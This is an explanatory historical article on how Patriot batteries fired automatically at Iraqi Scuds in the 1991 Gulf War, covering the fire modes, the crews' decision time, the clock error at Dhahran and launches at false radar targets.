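# Automatic fire, false targets and missile use by Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War

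## What was a Patriot battery in 1991, and what was it firing at?

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that Raytheon makes for the U.S. Army. In January and February 1991, while an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, American and Israeli crews used it to protect cities, ports and air bases in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi ballistic missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) calls this the first use of a ballistic missile defence in combat. In the opening days, each battery's computer decided when to fire. The batteries fired 158 interceptors during the war, including some at missiles that did not exist and some at pieces of missiles that had already broken up.

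### The battery and its crew

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, had one radar, one control van and up to eight launchers. Each launcher held four missiles, so a full battery had 32 missiles ready to fire. The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* lists the supporting equipment: a truck with two turbine generators, one of them a spare, and another truck with tall masts for the radio antennas.

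The radar is a phased array mounted on a trailer. Its flat antenna steers the beam electronically instead of spinning, and the crew turn the whole unit to face the direction from which they expect the worst attack. The radar searches the sky, tracks targets, checks whether an aircraft is friendly, and then tracks and guides the interceptors. By the manual's estimate, it does the work of nine radars in older systems.

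During an air battle, the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it. When launcher crews turn the key that switches their launcher to remote control, they have one minute to get at least 90 metres away. From then on, the station controls the launcher by radio. The people in the station get all their information about the sky from two screens and their headsets.

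Three people work there. The tactical control officer, who is one of the battery's platoon leaders or assistant platoon leaders, sits at one screen. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, sits at the other, and a third soldier runs the radios. Broadly, the assistant starts and watches engagements while the officer keeps the battery from shooting at friendly aircraft. This split makes sense in a war against aircraft, where shooting down a friendly plane is one of the worst mistakes a crew can make.

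The weapons control computer is in the same van. It turns successive radar returns into tracks, each of which records one object and its predicted path. It ranks the tracks by threat, prepares the launch and steers the interceptors. The crew can set it to automatic mode, in which it selects targets and launches unless a person stops it, or to semi-automatic mode, in which it proposes a target and an operator must order the launch.

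An interceptor is a little over five metres long and weighs about a tonne. According to Sullivan and colleagues, its motor burns for about 12 seconds and brings it to 1.5 kilometres per second. For most of the flight, the computer steers it using data from the ground radar. Close to the target, it switches to a method called track-via-missile. The radar illuminates the target, and the interceptor picks up the reflection and relays it to the van, where the computer works out a correction and sends it back up. When a small radar in the interceptor's fuze detects the target, it sets off the warhead, which throws out 45 kilograms of metal pellets. If the fuze detects nothing in the expected time, the interceptor blows itself up after a set delay as a safety measure, so a flash in the sky did not mean that an interceptor had encountered anything.

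Six batteries normally make a battalion. The battalion has a control van, the information and coordination central, with consoles and a computer much like those in the engagement control station but no radar. The batteries send it their tracks by radio data link. The van compares the tracks, passes targets to better-placed batteries, sends down orders, and keeps a link to the brigade above. It also supplies much of the data a battery's computer uses. According to the U.S. Army manual, the van normally sends every battery a common set of data before a fight, including the places to defend and the criteria for identifying a target. If jamming or a move cuts the link, the batteries can swap tracks and firing decisions among themselves.

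### An aircraft weapon, adapted in a hurry

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by the auditors of the U.S. Congress, the Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles that flew at up to about Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. A battery was meant to work in one place for only a few hours and then move so that the enemy could not find it. The Army first deployed Patriot in 1982 and adapted it for use against short-range ballistic missiles in two steps later that decade. The first step, PAC-1, changed the software so that the radar could track several such missiles at once and guide interceptors to them. The second, PAC-2, gave the interceptor a new fuze and heavier fragments, and was the version used in 1991. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had only a handful of PAC-2 missiles, and the production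 lines went to three shifts a day, seven days a week.

Before the war, no crew had used Patriot against a Scud. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions, and the Army learned largely from the attacks how the Iraqi missile flew. GAO counts six software changes during the conflict, each of which took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

### The Scud as a target

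"Scud" is NATO's nickname for a Soviet ballistic missile of the early 1960s, a descendant of the German V-2. Coalition forces also used the name for all the Iraqi versions. According to the Department of Defense's *Historical Background*, part of a post-war study of the attacks, all but about five of the missiles Iraq fired were of one model, the al-Hussein. Iraq had developed it during its war with Iran because an ordinary Scud could not reach Tehran. Iraqi engineers lengthened the tanks of some Scuds with sections cut from others and replaced the original warhead, which weighed about a tonne, with a lighter one. Sullivan and colleagues put the new warhead at about 300 kilograms, while the Department of Defense says only that it weighed less than 500. The changes doubled the range to about 600 kilometres.

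The engine of an al-Hussein burned for about 80 seconds, and the missile steered only during that time. It then coasted and typically landed a mile or two from its aiming point, which is why Iraq fired it at cities and large bases. Two properties of the al-Hussein made its fall hard to predict, even though the path of an unguided falling object should be easy to calculate.

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) measured engagements on television news footage. They estimate that a Scud was travelling at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres per second at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres, where a typical interception took place. GAO's text gives a lower speed, about Mach 5 or 1.7 kilometres per second, without naming an altitude. But a table in the same report converts errors in the computer's clock into metres of Scud flight using a speed of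 about 2 kilometres per second, so the higher figure is the better one for the moment of interception. Lower down, the air slowed the missile sharply. On the figures that Sullivan and colleagues use, it had lost about half its speed by the time it was down to 3 kilometres.

An interceptor met the Scud almost head-on, and the gap between them closed at 3.0 to 3.5 kilometres per second. The interceptor's warhead was lethal within roughly five to ten metres, which the two missiles covered in about three thousandths of a second, so only a machine could time the explosion. The decision to launch came only a little earlier. In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January that Lewis and Postol reconstructed from video, the first interceptor left its launcher roughly half a minute before the Scud hit the ground. They warn that their timeline is very approximate because video gives only a two-dimensional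 view.

The al-Hussein also usually broke apart as it came down. A Scud's rocket body stays attached to the warhead after the engine stops, whereas more modern ballistic missiles drop it. The al-Hussein hit the thick lower air faster than the original Scud, and its long tanks and light warhead moved its centre of gravity further back. It may also have come in at a slant, which would have put heavy sideways loads on the body. Sullivan and colleagues offer these as contributing causes and do not choose between them. The breakup left a warhead section, sometimes with part of the body still attached, and a long stream of debris behind it. Some of the debris was large, and the Department of Defense's *Scud Incidents in the Riyadh Area* records that on 22 January a Scud body without its warhead and tail came down nearly intact on a street in Riyadh. On the videos, some Scuds appear to follow a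 corkscrew path rather than a smooth curve.

None of this was new in 1991. Iranian reports from the earlier war had already noted that the al-Hussein frequently broke into pieces.

### Warning from orbit

A Patriot crew could be warned of an attack before its own radar detected the missile. American satellites with infrared sensors could detect the heat of a launch, and the armed forces had built a system that passed the warning to the whole Gulf theatre and to Israel within minutes. A battery typically engaged six or seven minutes after the alert. Its radar picked up a Scud at about 110 kilometres, which is only about a minute's flight at 2 kilometres per second.

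The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how the satellites could at first mistake the heat from exploding bombs, flares and the demolition of ammunition stores for a missile launch. Because people needed every minute to reach shelter, those monitoring the satellites sent out warnings before they were certain. The study found at least 60 false alarms in the Gulf theatre and attributes most of them to these early misreadings. Such false alarms made soldiers put on gas masks. They are different from false targets, a false target being a track in a Patriot battery's own computer that does not correspond to a real missile.

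### From 17 January to 26 February

The air war began on 17 January. Shortly after four that morning, units around Dhahran, a Saudi air base and port area on the Gulf, put on protective gear in response to a Scud warning. Some reports later recorded impacts and even fragments, although Iraq had fired nothing at Saudi Arabia.

A battery at Dhahran fired the first Patriots of the war just after four in the morning on 18 January. The Department of Defense later concluded that the target was false, and no satellite had given warning of it. At the time, the Pentagon announced that a battery had shot down an Iraqi missile, according to press accounts gathered by Human Rights Watch. The claim was easy to believe because eight Iraqi missiles hit the area of Tel Aviv and Haifa that same morning.

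A real attack on Saudi Arabia came two days later, on 20 January. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, Iraq fired two Scuds at Dhahran at 9:43 that evening, then two more at Dhahran and four at Riyadh within about three hours. After three days of warnings and Patriot launches with no incoming missile, crews now had real missiles on their screens. In Israel, Patriot first engaged a Scud on the evening of 22 January, but the warhead still exploded in Ramat Gan, a suburb of Tel Aviv.

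After these almost daily attacks, the rate dropped. Riyadh went nearly five days without an attack before a single missile came on 3 February, and in mid-February Iraq began firing at a new target, the area around King Khalid Military City in northern Saudi Arabia. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers, nearly a fifth of the Department of Defense's battle deaths in the war. The last missile fired at the Gulf states passed over Dhahran early on 26 February and fell into the sea off Qatar.

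### How many Scuds, and how many engagements?

Published totals for the Scuds range from 81 to 97, mostly because the sources counted different things. The U.S. Space Command counted 97 launches detected by satellite, which would include missiles that failed soon afterwards. The count of 81 leaves out five to eight such failures. The Department of Defense settled on 88 missiles that arrived in or near the countries under attack. Of these, 46 came down in the Gulf theatre: 19 in the east around Dhahran, Bahrain and Qatar, 18 in the Riyadh area and nine in the north. The Department of Defense's *Scud Incidents in the KKMC and Hafir Al Batin Areas* reports that the other 42 reached Israel or fell just short. Sullivan and colleagues use a figure of about 80 for Israel and Saudi Arabia.

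Batteries fired at roughly half of the Scuds. The Army counts all the interceptors fired at one Scud as one engagement, whether or not any hit. It first claimed 47 engagements. Lewis and Postol report that it later lowered the number slightly, to 16 or 17 in Israel and 27 to 29 in Saudi Arabia. Sullivan and colleagues use a figure of 44, including 16 in Israel. The exact number was still secret when they wrote.

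The other half went unopposed for several reasons. No battery in Israel engaged anything before 22 January. In Saudi Arabia, crews deliberately let many Scuds pass because the computer predicted they would land outside the zone the battery had to defend; around Hafir al-Batin on 14 February, they tracked the incoming missiles and held their fire. Two days later, a Scud landed in the harbour of Al Jubayl, about 150 metres from ammunition on a pier, while the local battery was down for maintenance.

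Two Patriot batteries were within range of the barracks near Dhahran on 25 February. One was out of order, and the other had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart. Over that time, a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. GAO calculated that this would make the radar look for the Scud almost 700 metres from where it was, and the battery never fired.

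## What did automatic mode decide, and what was left to the crew?

In both automatic and semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery's computer detected each target, tracked it, classified it, worked out what it threatened and chose when to fire. The battery at Dhahran that never fired on 25 February failed early in this sequence. The two modes differed only at the end, in whether a person had to order the launch.

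The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual describes the sequence for engaging aircraft and predates the PAC-2 upgrade. GAO investigators later outlined how the 1991 software handled a Scud. The manual gives more detail on individual switches and settings, though the Army may have changed some of them when it adapted the system for use against missiles.

### Finding an object and predicting its path

During an attack, the computer swept the radar beam through an assigned part of the sky. Someone, normally at the battalion, had entered the limits of this search sector beforehand. The tactical control assistant could narrow the sector during a fight but not widen it.

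A single radar return gives a position and nothing more. To follow an object, the computer had to find it a second time, and by then a Scud had moved on. The solution was a calculation that GAO calls the range gate. If a return had the characteristics of a Scud, the computer took the object's position, its velocity and the time since the detection, and predicted where the object would be at the next look:

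predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The computer marked out a small region of sky around the object's predicted position and ignored returns from anywhere else. If a return came from inside the region, the computer treated the object as a confirmed Scud. It then predicted the next position from the new one, and the successive positions formed the track.

GAO's figures for the clock error imply that the region where the system looked for its target was only about 275 metres long. After eight hours of running, the error displaced the region by 55 metres, and Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent of its length. After 20 hours the displacement was 137 metres, and officials in the Army's Patriot project office estimated that the shift would then reach 50 per cent, at which the system lost the target. A Scud crosses 275 metres in about a seventh of a second, so a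 timing error of seven hundredths of a second was enough for the system to lose it.

A second radar return in the expected place showed only that something had moved as a Scud would, not whether it carried a warhead.

The crew had no part in the prediction or the confirmation and could only end the tracking. If the assistant selected a track and pressed the drop-track switch, the battery discarded all its data on that object. But if the object was still inside the search sector, the radar would probably find it again and begin a new track. If other batteries had been following it, the battalion's computer would also send back its recorded identity. The crew could also stop the radar from transmitting, which ended the search and all tracking at once and destroyed any interceptors already in flight.

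### Deciding what the object was and what it threatened

Operators set the software in advance to intercept aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. According to GAO, they set it to intercept ballistic missiles during the war. The computer compared tracks with stored data on how a Scud moves, including its speed, direction and altitude. An al-Hussein was easy to tell from an aircraft because it fell about three times as fast as the Mach 2 aircraft the Army had designed the system to counter.

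Aircraft needed a more elaborate procedure. The computer added points when a track behaved as a friendly aircraft should, for example by flying in an agreed corridor or answering a coded radio challenge, and subtracted points when it broke a rule. The crew chose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war. An operator could overrule any total by pressing a switch that labelled the track a friend, and the computer never fired at a track with that label.

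The next check was the weapons control status, a standing order from higher headquarters that the battery set with one of three switches. Under "free", the computer could fire by itself at hostile and unidentified tracks, and under "tight", only at hostile ones. Under "hold", it could not fire by itself, but an operator could still order a launch at a hostile track. If nobody pressed a switch, the battery was in "tight". Against aircraft, pressing "hold" therefore made automatic mode work much like semi-automatic mode. The Army may have had different rules for ballistic missiles.

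The computer then worked out whether the target threatened anything the battery had to protect. The crew or the battalion had already entered a list of defended places, each a circle on the map with a priority from 1 to 8. A battery could store 16 places and use six at a time. It did not defend its own position unless someone had listed it.

An aircraft can turn, so the computer could only estimate which of the defended places the pilot might attack. A Scud was unguided, so the computer could predict where it would land, though less reliably if the missile was breaking up, and check whether that point was inside the defended zone. The people who drew the zone hours or days before an attack had therefore already decided which Scuds a battery in automatic mode would fire at.

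### Ordering the launch

Tracks that passed these checks joined a queue, which the computer re-sorted every second with the most urgent targets at the top. For each one it calculated how soon an interceptor would have a good chance of a kill. It also calculated how soon it would be too late to fire:

time left to launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

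If a target was 40 seconds from the defended place and an interceptor needed 17 seconds to get there, 23 seconds remained.

The assistant could press a switch to show the queue on the screen. When the queue was re-sorted, a track number blinked, but the displayed order did not change until the assistant pressed the switch again.

In semi-automatic mode the computer did not launch missiles on its own. To fire, the assistant had to select a track and press the engage switch after the chance of a kill had become good and before time ran out.

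In automatic mode the screen showed a countdown to launch, and at zero the computer fired. The crew could give themselves up to 30 seconds to intervene by setting what the U.S. Army calls the operator override time. A track had to stay on the queue for at least that long before the computer could fire at it. A dash in front of the countdown meant that the battery would already have fired without this delay.

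In both modes the computer made a last check just before launch. It cancelled the engagement if someone had put a cease-fire or a hold on the track, or had reclassified it as friendly. It also sent another coded challenge in case the target was a friendly aircraft. Then it chose a launcher, based on the crew's earlier decision to empty the launchers evenly or one at a time. It reserved radar time for guidance and sent the launch command. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later manual, the software also set the PAC-2's fuze to suit the kind of target.

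In either mode, the operator could still abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an essay that draws on the author's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the system. If the computer had no result after a set delay, it recorded a miss and evaluated the target for engagement again. In automatic mode, it could then launch another interceptor without any human action.

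### How long the crew had

A rough calculation of the time available between detection and launch starts from the radar's detection range of about 110 kilometres and assumes that the Scud was heading for a point close to the battery. In *Operation Desert Storm*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as GAO's director for Army issues, Davis (1992) put the al-Hussein's speed at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second (2.0 to 2.2 kilometres per second).

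The other figures come from an engagement a television crew filmed in Riyadh on 26 January. Lewis and Postol estimate that the Scud was at an altitude of about 13 kilometres 14 seconds before it hit the ground. If it came down at 45 degrees, it still had about 18 kilometres to fly, and the 14 seconds allow for the denser air at low altitude slowing it down. They estimate that about 31 seconds passed between the first Patriot launch and the warhead's impact.

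| | Scud at 2.2 km/s | Scud at 2.0 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| First 92 km after detection | 42 s | 46 s |
| Last 18 km, slowing down | 14 s | 14 s |
| Detection to impact | 56 s | 60 s |
| Minus first launch to impact | 31 s | 31 s |
| Time before the first launch | 25 s | 29 s |

So the crew had a little under half a minute. If the Scud had fallen vertically instead of at the assumed angle, they would have had only two or three seconds more. The 31 seconds may also be slightly too long. Lewis and Postol report that the Patriot's motor burned out after 12 seconds, that the camera found the Scud two or three seconds later, and that 14 seconds then remained, which adds up to 28 or 29 seconds. That would give the crew another two or three seconds.

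In practice the crew had less than the full interval. After the first radar return, the computer had to find the object again, classify it and predict where it would land before a track could appear on the screen. Someone then had to notice the track and understand it. The override setting also had to fit into this interval. If it worked for missiles as it did for aircraft, the longest setting, 30 seconds, would have used up all the time before this launch and delayed the interceptor.

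Time was short partly because Iraqi engineers had made the al-Hussein faster than the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had prepared for. Davis gave the Soviet missile's speed as 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. At a constant speed, it would have needed 61 to 69 seconds to cover 110 kilometres. The al-Hussein needed 50 to 55, which cut the time available by more than ten seconds. The Army and its contractors changed the software within a week in August 1990 so that batteries could engage the faster missile at all.

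It was possible to fire later than the battery did on 26 January. Video of an engagement in Riyadh the night before shows a Patriot flying for a little over nine seconds and exploding near a Scud, at an altitude that Lewis and Postol estimate at 2.5 kilometres. A flash on the ground, which they attribute to the Scud's warhead, followed 4.2 seconds later, so the Patriot was launched less than 14 seconds before the impact. If the radar had detected the Scud at the usual distance, the battery would have had about 45 seconds before that launch, but it is unclear whether the battery waited or its radar found the target late. An interception so low left no time for a second attempt if the first failed. Davis describes two software changes made after the first engagements, one of which was meant to raise the altitude at which Patriot intercepted the Scud. A higher interception requires an earlier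 launch, so that change probably shortened the time for a decision.

A satellite alert gave a crew six or seven minutes' warning, but the Scud was beyond the range of the battery's own radar for more than nine-tenths of that time. Until the radar picked it up, the crew could get to their screens, check the launchers and talk to the battalion, but they could not examine the target because they had no track of it. The satellite's detection of a launch could not show whether a track that appeared over Riyadh minutes later was a warhead, a piece of a rocket body or noise. The computer also did not wait for an alert before firing, as the Patriot launch at Dhahran on 18 January had shown.

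### Why use automatic mode against missiles?

Hawley argues that crews had no alternative to automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In his view, engaging these missiles requires more automated support than semi-automatic mode provides, because the details are "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

The computer steered the interceptor and timed its explosion in both automatic and semi-automatic modes, but in automatic mode it also ordered the launch. Twenty-five seconds was long enough for a crew to press a switch, and crews did take back control of launching later in the war. But it left little time to question a track, call the battalion and get an answer, especially when several tracks appeared together. When two Scuds approached Dhahran together on 20 January, a crew in semi-automatic mode would have had to select each one and order each launch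 separately.

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual names automatic as the preferred mode because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Before it worried about Scuds, the Army expected a full battalion, with 192 missiles ready to fire, to face large formations of Soviet aircraft. One assistant choosing targets by hand could quickly fall behind against so many aircraft.

Hawley remembers the doctrine differently. He writes that when the Army first fielded Patriot, in January 1984 by his account, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode, though some in the Army wanted it to be the normal way to operate. Both accounts could be true if the Army changed its guidance between 1984 and February 1987, when the manual appeared. For the years just before the war, the manual is the better evidence, since the Army wrote it at the time and Hawley was writing three decades later. But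 the manual's instruction was not an absolute order, because elsewhere in it the Army leaves the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once people had given Safeguard permission to fight, its computer conducted most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that would fire at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft and many other objects. In studies before 1984, he and his colleagues found evidence that its automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that the software could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous cases.

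That objection seems weaker against Scuds, because a person was kept in charge of the launch mainly to protect friendly aircraft, and no aircraft descends from the upper atmosphere at 2 kilometres per second. A crew that trusted the computer to recognise a ballistic missile could reasonably have thought automatic fire safe for friendly pilots. But their safety then depended on the computer classifying tracks correctly. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to the computer wrongly classifying or identifying tracks in automatic mode. No Patriot hit a friendly aircraft in these incidents.

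The crews may have been able to limit the risk by letting the computer engage only ballistic missiles automatically. Hawley describes batteries in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A similar setting in 1991 would fit GAO's description of crews instructing the system to intercept that type of target, although GAO does not describe a separate mode.

### Did soldiers have a role in the decision to fire?

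According to the Department of Defense's post-war study, computers directed the batteries' responses early in the air war, and soldiers "did not have a role in the fire, no-fire decisions". Units later switched to a mode in which operators decided when to fire. The Department calls this mode manual, but it is the semi-automatic mode in the Army's manuals.

Hawley describes automatic mode as one in which the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The U.S. Army wrote in 1987 that operators in this mode mainly monitor the system but can override it and order launches themselves. Its *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), published after the war, also states that the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision". Crews also shaped the system's decisions before any Scud appeared by entering which places to defend and which kinds of target to intercept.

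The two versions are easier to reconcile if the Department of Defense meant that nobody had to approve a launch. That was true in automatic mode, when the battery could fire unless an operator intervened. Semi-automatic mode required an operator to act before the battery could fire.

Hawley credits the crew with less control than his description of the two modes suggests. He calls automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" and complains that it gives an operator few chances to influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement. Most of the many switches listed in the manual either take effect before the attack or stop something altogether. An operator could forbid a launch, drop a track or shut down the radar, but none of these controls made the computer examine one doubtful track for longer while it continued to engage the others. The closest was a hold on that track, but to use it the operator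 had to doubt the track before the countdown ended.

The crew's ability to stop an automatic launch in January 1991 depended largely on the operator override time. If it was set to zero, the computer could launch as soon as a track met its conditions, perhaps before anyone had read the track number. A setting of 10 or 15 seconds would have given an attentive crew a real chance to stop a launch while still letting the battery fire in time. It is unclear which setting the batteries used.

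## Why did batteries fire at missiles that were not there?

Iraq's first missile attack of the war had already begun when a Patriot battery at Dhahran fired on the morning of 18 January. Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund (1993), in *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*, put the first Scud attack on Israel at about 2 a.m. Israeli time, or 3 a.m. in Saudi Arabia. An American unit logged at 3:15 that Scuds were in flight, most towards Israel but possibly one towards Dhahran, according to the Department of Defense's *Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List*. At least some Americans in Saudi Arabia were therefore expecting a missile more than an hour before the battery fired.

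### The launch at Dhahran

Battery A of the 2nd Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, guarded the airport. According to an Army history quoted in the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Missile Defender Day*, the crew on duty received an alert at about half past four, with a signal to put on gas masks and chemical suits. The battery then fired two interceptors "without satellite cuing", meaning without a satellite warning, and the episode was over in seconds. The history does not identify the source of the alert, but it was most likely the battery's own radar, since there was no satellite warning.

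The Los Angeles Times' *Oft-Criticized Patriot Missile Does Its Job*, a report from that day, is good evidence of what people on the base believed. An Army reservist told the paper that he saw a light in the sky from his balcony and at first took it for a plane, and that a Patriot then shot it down with a flash and a boom. A captain estimated that the Scud was at 30,000 feet, about nine kilometres, when the Patriot stopped it. Soldiers screamed "Gas!" and headed for a secure building. Within hours, military authorities had determined that the Scud carried no chemicals, and the paper even reported that it had apparently come from a mobile launcher in Kuwait.

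All of this could have happened without a Scud. An interceptor that detects no target blows itself up, which produces a flash and a boom, and the light may well have been a plane. The Department of Defense later collected other reports that were just as definite. One Army unit reported seeing a Scud heading south. Another report described three missiles coming at Dhahran, with one hitting Khobar, a nearby town where American troops lived. Three powerful explosions shook the air base, and one division's chronology attributes them to a friendly aircraft dropping bombs in a designated disposal area. The crew of a chemical reconnaissance vehicle searched for traces of a chemical weapon and found none.

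The Army credited Battery A with the first successful interception of a Scud. In the Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent*, an unnamed British officer says he heard at an intelligence briefing that Patriots at a port on the Gulf had destroyed two more Scuds at about the same time. An American oil worker who lived near the Ras Tannurah refinery remembered two booms at about 3:30. Iraq fired nothing at Saudi Arabia until the evening of 20 January, so if a battery at the port did launch, there was no Iraqi missile for it to hit.

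Researchers for the Department of Defense found only one correct record from the time, the 18 January log of the chemical and nuclear warfare desk at U.S. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war. Almost everyone else continued to believe that there had been a Scud. Human Rights Watch, writing in 1991, dated the first Iraqi missile strikes on Saudi Arabia to dawn that day. In *Scudbusters of Desert Storm*, Waldrep (2016), an Army major, still wrote that the battery destroyed a Scud within seconds. The Department of Defense's online timeline lists the interception as a success, although the department's own study of the attacks had concluded that there was no missile. The timeline gives the date as 17 January, which was still the date in Washington, eight hours behind Dhahran. As Arms Control Wonk points out, an American missile defence lobby group holds an annual awards ceremony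 to commemorate the engagement and dates it to 15 January, two days before the war began.

### How stray signals became a target

In September 1992, an Army official publicly admitted that electronic noise from American equipment had caused batteries to launch Patriots in the first week of the war. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the radar's design left its back open to stray signals, and software flaws led the system to process those signals as if they were real returns. The signals came from airborne radar planes, airport radars, test equipment, communications systems and the jamming pods that fighters carry to confuse enemy radars. The radar planes were themselves part of the air defence network, since they passed warnings of Iraqi aircraft to the Patriot batteries.

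The notes to the Department of Defense study show that this explanation comes from one article, by Joseph Lovece in the trade newspaper *Defense Week*. Lewis and Postol cite the same article when they write that about 24 interceptors "were launched at empty airspace", so their account does not independently confirm the explanation. It is still credible because the official was admitting a fault in the Army's own weapon, and because the Army's remedy, covering the backs of the radars, makes sense only if signals were getting in there.

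The Department does not explain how a stray signal could turn into the track of a falling missile. The steps that follow are a reconstruction of how it could have happened, based on general principles of radar.

A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It takes the direction of an object from where the beam is pointing and the distance from the time the echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

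Each millionth of a second of delay adds 150 metres to the calculated distance. The computer has no echo to compare with a signal that leaks in from behind, so it would presumably place an object somewhere along the beam, at a distance that depended only on when the signal arrived.

The computer confirmed an object only if a second return came from inside the 275-metre region where it had predicted the object would be. That length corresponds to a little under two millionths of a second of delay. If the radar was accepting echoes from up to 110 kilometres away, the region covered one part in 400 of that distance, so a random burst of noise had roughly a 1-in-400 chance of landing in it. This test would reject most single bursts, but it was a much weaker filter for a radar that searched the sky day and night among hundreds of transmitters. Over several days, a rare run of coincidences could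 be expected somewhere.

Many of the signals were also regular, which makes a coincidence much more likely. An airport radar pulses in a steady rhythm. If a Patriot radar were pulsing in nearly the same rhythm, each stray pulse would arrive slightly earlier in the listening period than the one before, and the computer would calculate that an object was approaching at a constant speed. To imitate a Scud at 2 kilometres per second, the arrival time would have to shift by about 13 millionths of a second every second. In this simplest case, the two rhythms would need to differ by only 13 parts in a million.

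Such a track could have passed the later checks as well:

- **Speed and altitude.** The beam pointed upwards, so an object that seemed to come closer along it would also seem to descend, as a Scud does.
- **Predicted landing point.** A path straight down the beam ends at the radar. In *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an official Army history of the war, the zone that a battery defended is an area 6 to 12 miles across around the battery itself. The false missile would therefore have appeared to be heading for a place the battery had to protect.
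- **Identification.** A false target cannot answer a coded radio challenge, but neither can a Scud.

These checks could distinguish a Scud from an aircraft, or a dangerous Scud from a harmless one, but none tested whether an object was there at all. The first step that required a solid object was track-via-missile guidance at the end of an interceptor's flight, after the battery had fired.

The lack of a satellite warning could have alerted a crew to the mistake before it fired, but the crew could not rely on this much. The Army history's appendix describes serious communications problems. Patriot's radios lacked the range for the brigade's command post to alert every battery to a Scud launch, and in some cases even the battalion could not do so. When no warning came, a crew could not tell whether Iraq had fired nothing or the warning had failed to get through.

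The timing of the fault is harder to explain. The Army had sent a Patriot battery to Dhahran in August 1990, and the airport presumably had radars before then. Yet the launch of 18 January came about 25 hours after the air war began. Equipment that came into heavy use with the bombing, such as the jamming pods, may have triggered the fault. Or batteries may not have been in automatic mode with live missiles until the war began, in which case earlier false tracks would not have led to a launch.

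This fault was unrelated to the clock error that kept a battery at Dhahran from firing on 25 February, and shielding would not have fixed that error.

### Twenty false detections in six days

The Department of Defense counts 20 false detections by Patriot radars from 18 to 23 January. Batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at some of these false targets. The count comes from messages and logs that soldiers wrote during the war, often in a hurry, and several of the cases in it are uncertain.

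The first morning was the worst documented and perhaps the busiest. Besides the target engaged at about 4:30, one source reports six more Scuds near Dhahran at 5:25, none of which hit the ground. The Department treats all seven as false targets.

An entry for Riyadh lists six Scuds at 2:35 on 20 January, five of them destroyed. Whether that time is local or universal, it is many hours before the first real attack on Saudi Arabia. The Department thinks the batteries were probably firing at false targets but cannot confirm it. A Los Angeles Times report on the attacks that evening offers a hint of confirmation. It mentions an unusual statement from the official Saudi Press Agency that two Patriots in Riyadh had gone off by accident because of a technical error. The paper gives no date for the accident, so it may not be the same event. Even so, the Saudi agency had publicly blamed the equipment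 while American spokesmen were still announcing interceptions.

Two doubtful cases come from the base at King Khalid Military City. On 22 January, at 17:45, a battery there supposedly destroyed a Scud's warhead. One source noted that there had been no warning, and another suspected a software glitch. The Department concludes, though not with certainty, that the battery fired at a false target. A few sources report that the base's Patriots engaged one or two Scuds at about 23:00 the following night, but others are sceptical. Iraq had fired real Scuds at Dhahran and Riyadh about six minutes earlier, so anyone who heard of launches at the base had good reason to believe there was another missile. This is the last case the Department found of Patriots firing at a false target.

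On 21 January, shortly after the first real attack on Riyadh, a unit recorded that 17 Scuds had come over the city and that Patriots had shot down 14 of them, though only about four had come. The Army's headquarters in the theatre explained the figure of 14 by saying that some Patriots had gone after other Patriots. If so, the batteries were tracking solid objects but misclassified them. This explanation rests on a remark in a single entry, however, and the simpler one is that people had counted the same explosions several times.

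### How one event became many

After the war, the Army's Center for Unit Records Research used old logs and messages to compile a list of Scud attacks on coalition forces. Several veterans obtained the list and accused the Department of Defense of hiding the true number of attacks. The entries added up to 344 missiles, compared with the Department's figure of 46 for Saudi Arabia and its neighbours.

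The Department reviewed the list entry by entry and classed 232 of the 344 as repeats or likely repeats of attacks already listed. Another 33 came from entries that listed too many missiles for real attacks, and six matched no known event. Another 27 were false targets. This figure is higher than the 20 false detections mainly because it includes nine surplus Scuds from the Riyadh report of 21 January.

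The launch at Dhahran on 18 January shows how the repeats arose. These are some of the entries it produced:

| Date and time on the list | What the list reports | The Department's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January, no time | One Scud destroyed at Dhahran | Reaction to false radar targets |
| 18 January, 00:30 | One Scud at Dhahran, not engaged | Same event; probably a slip for 03:00 |
| 18 January, 04:20 | One Scud destroyed at King Fahd airport | Same event; the airport is near Dhahran |
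| 18 January, 09:30 | One Scud engaged at King Khalid airport | Same event; the time is that of a staff briefing |
| 18 February, 02:15 | Three Scuds at Dhahran | Probably January; the month in the log is unclear |

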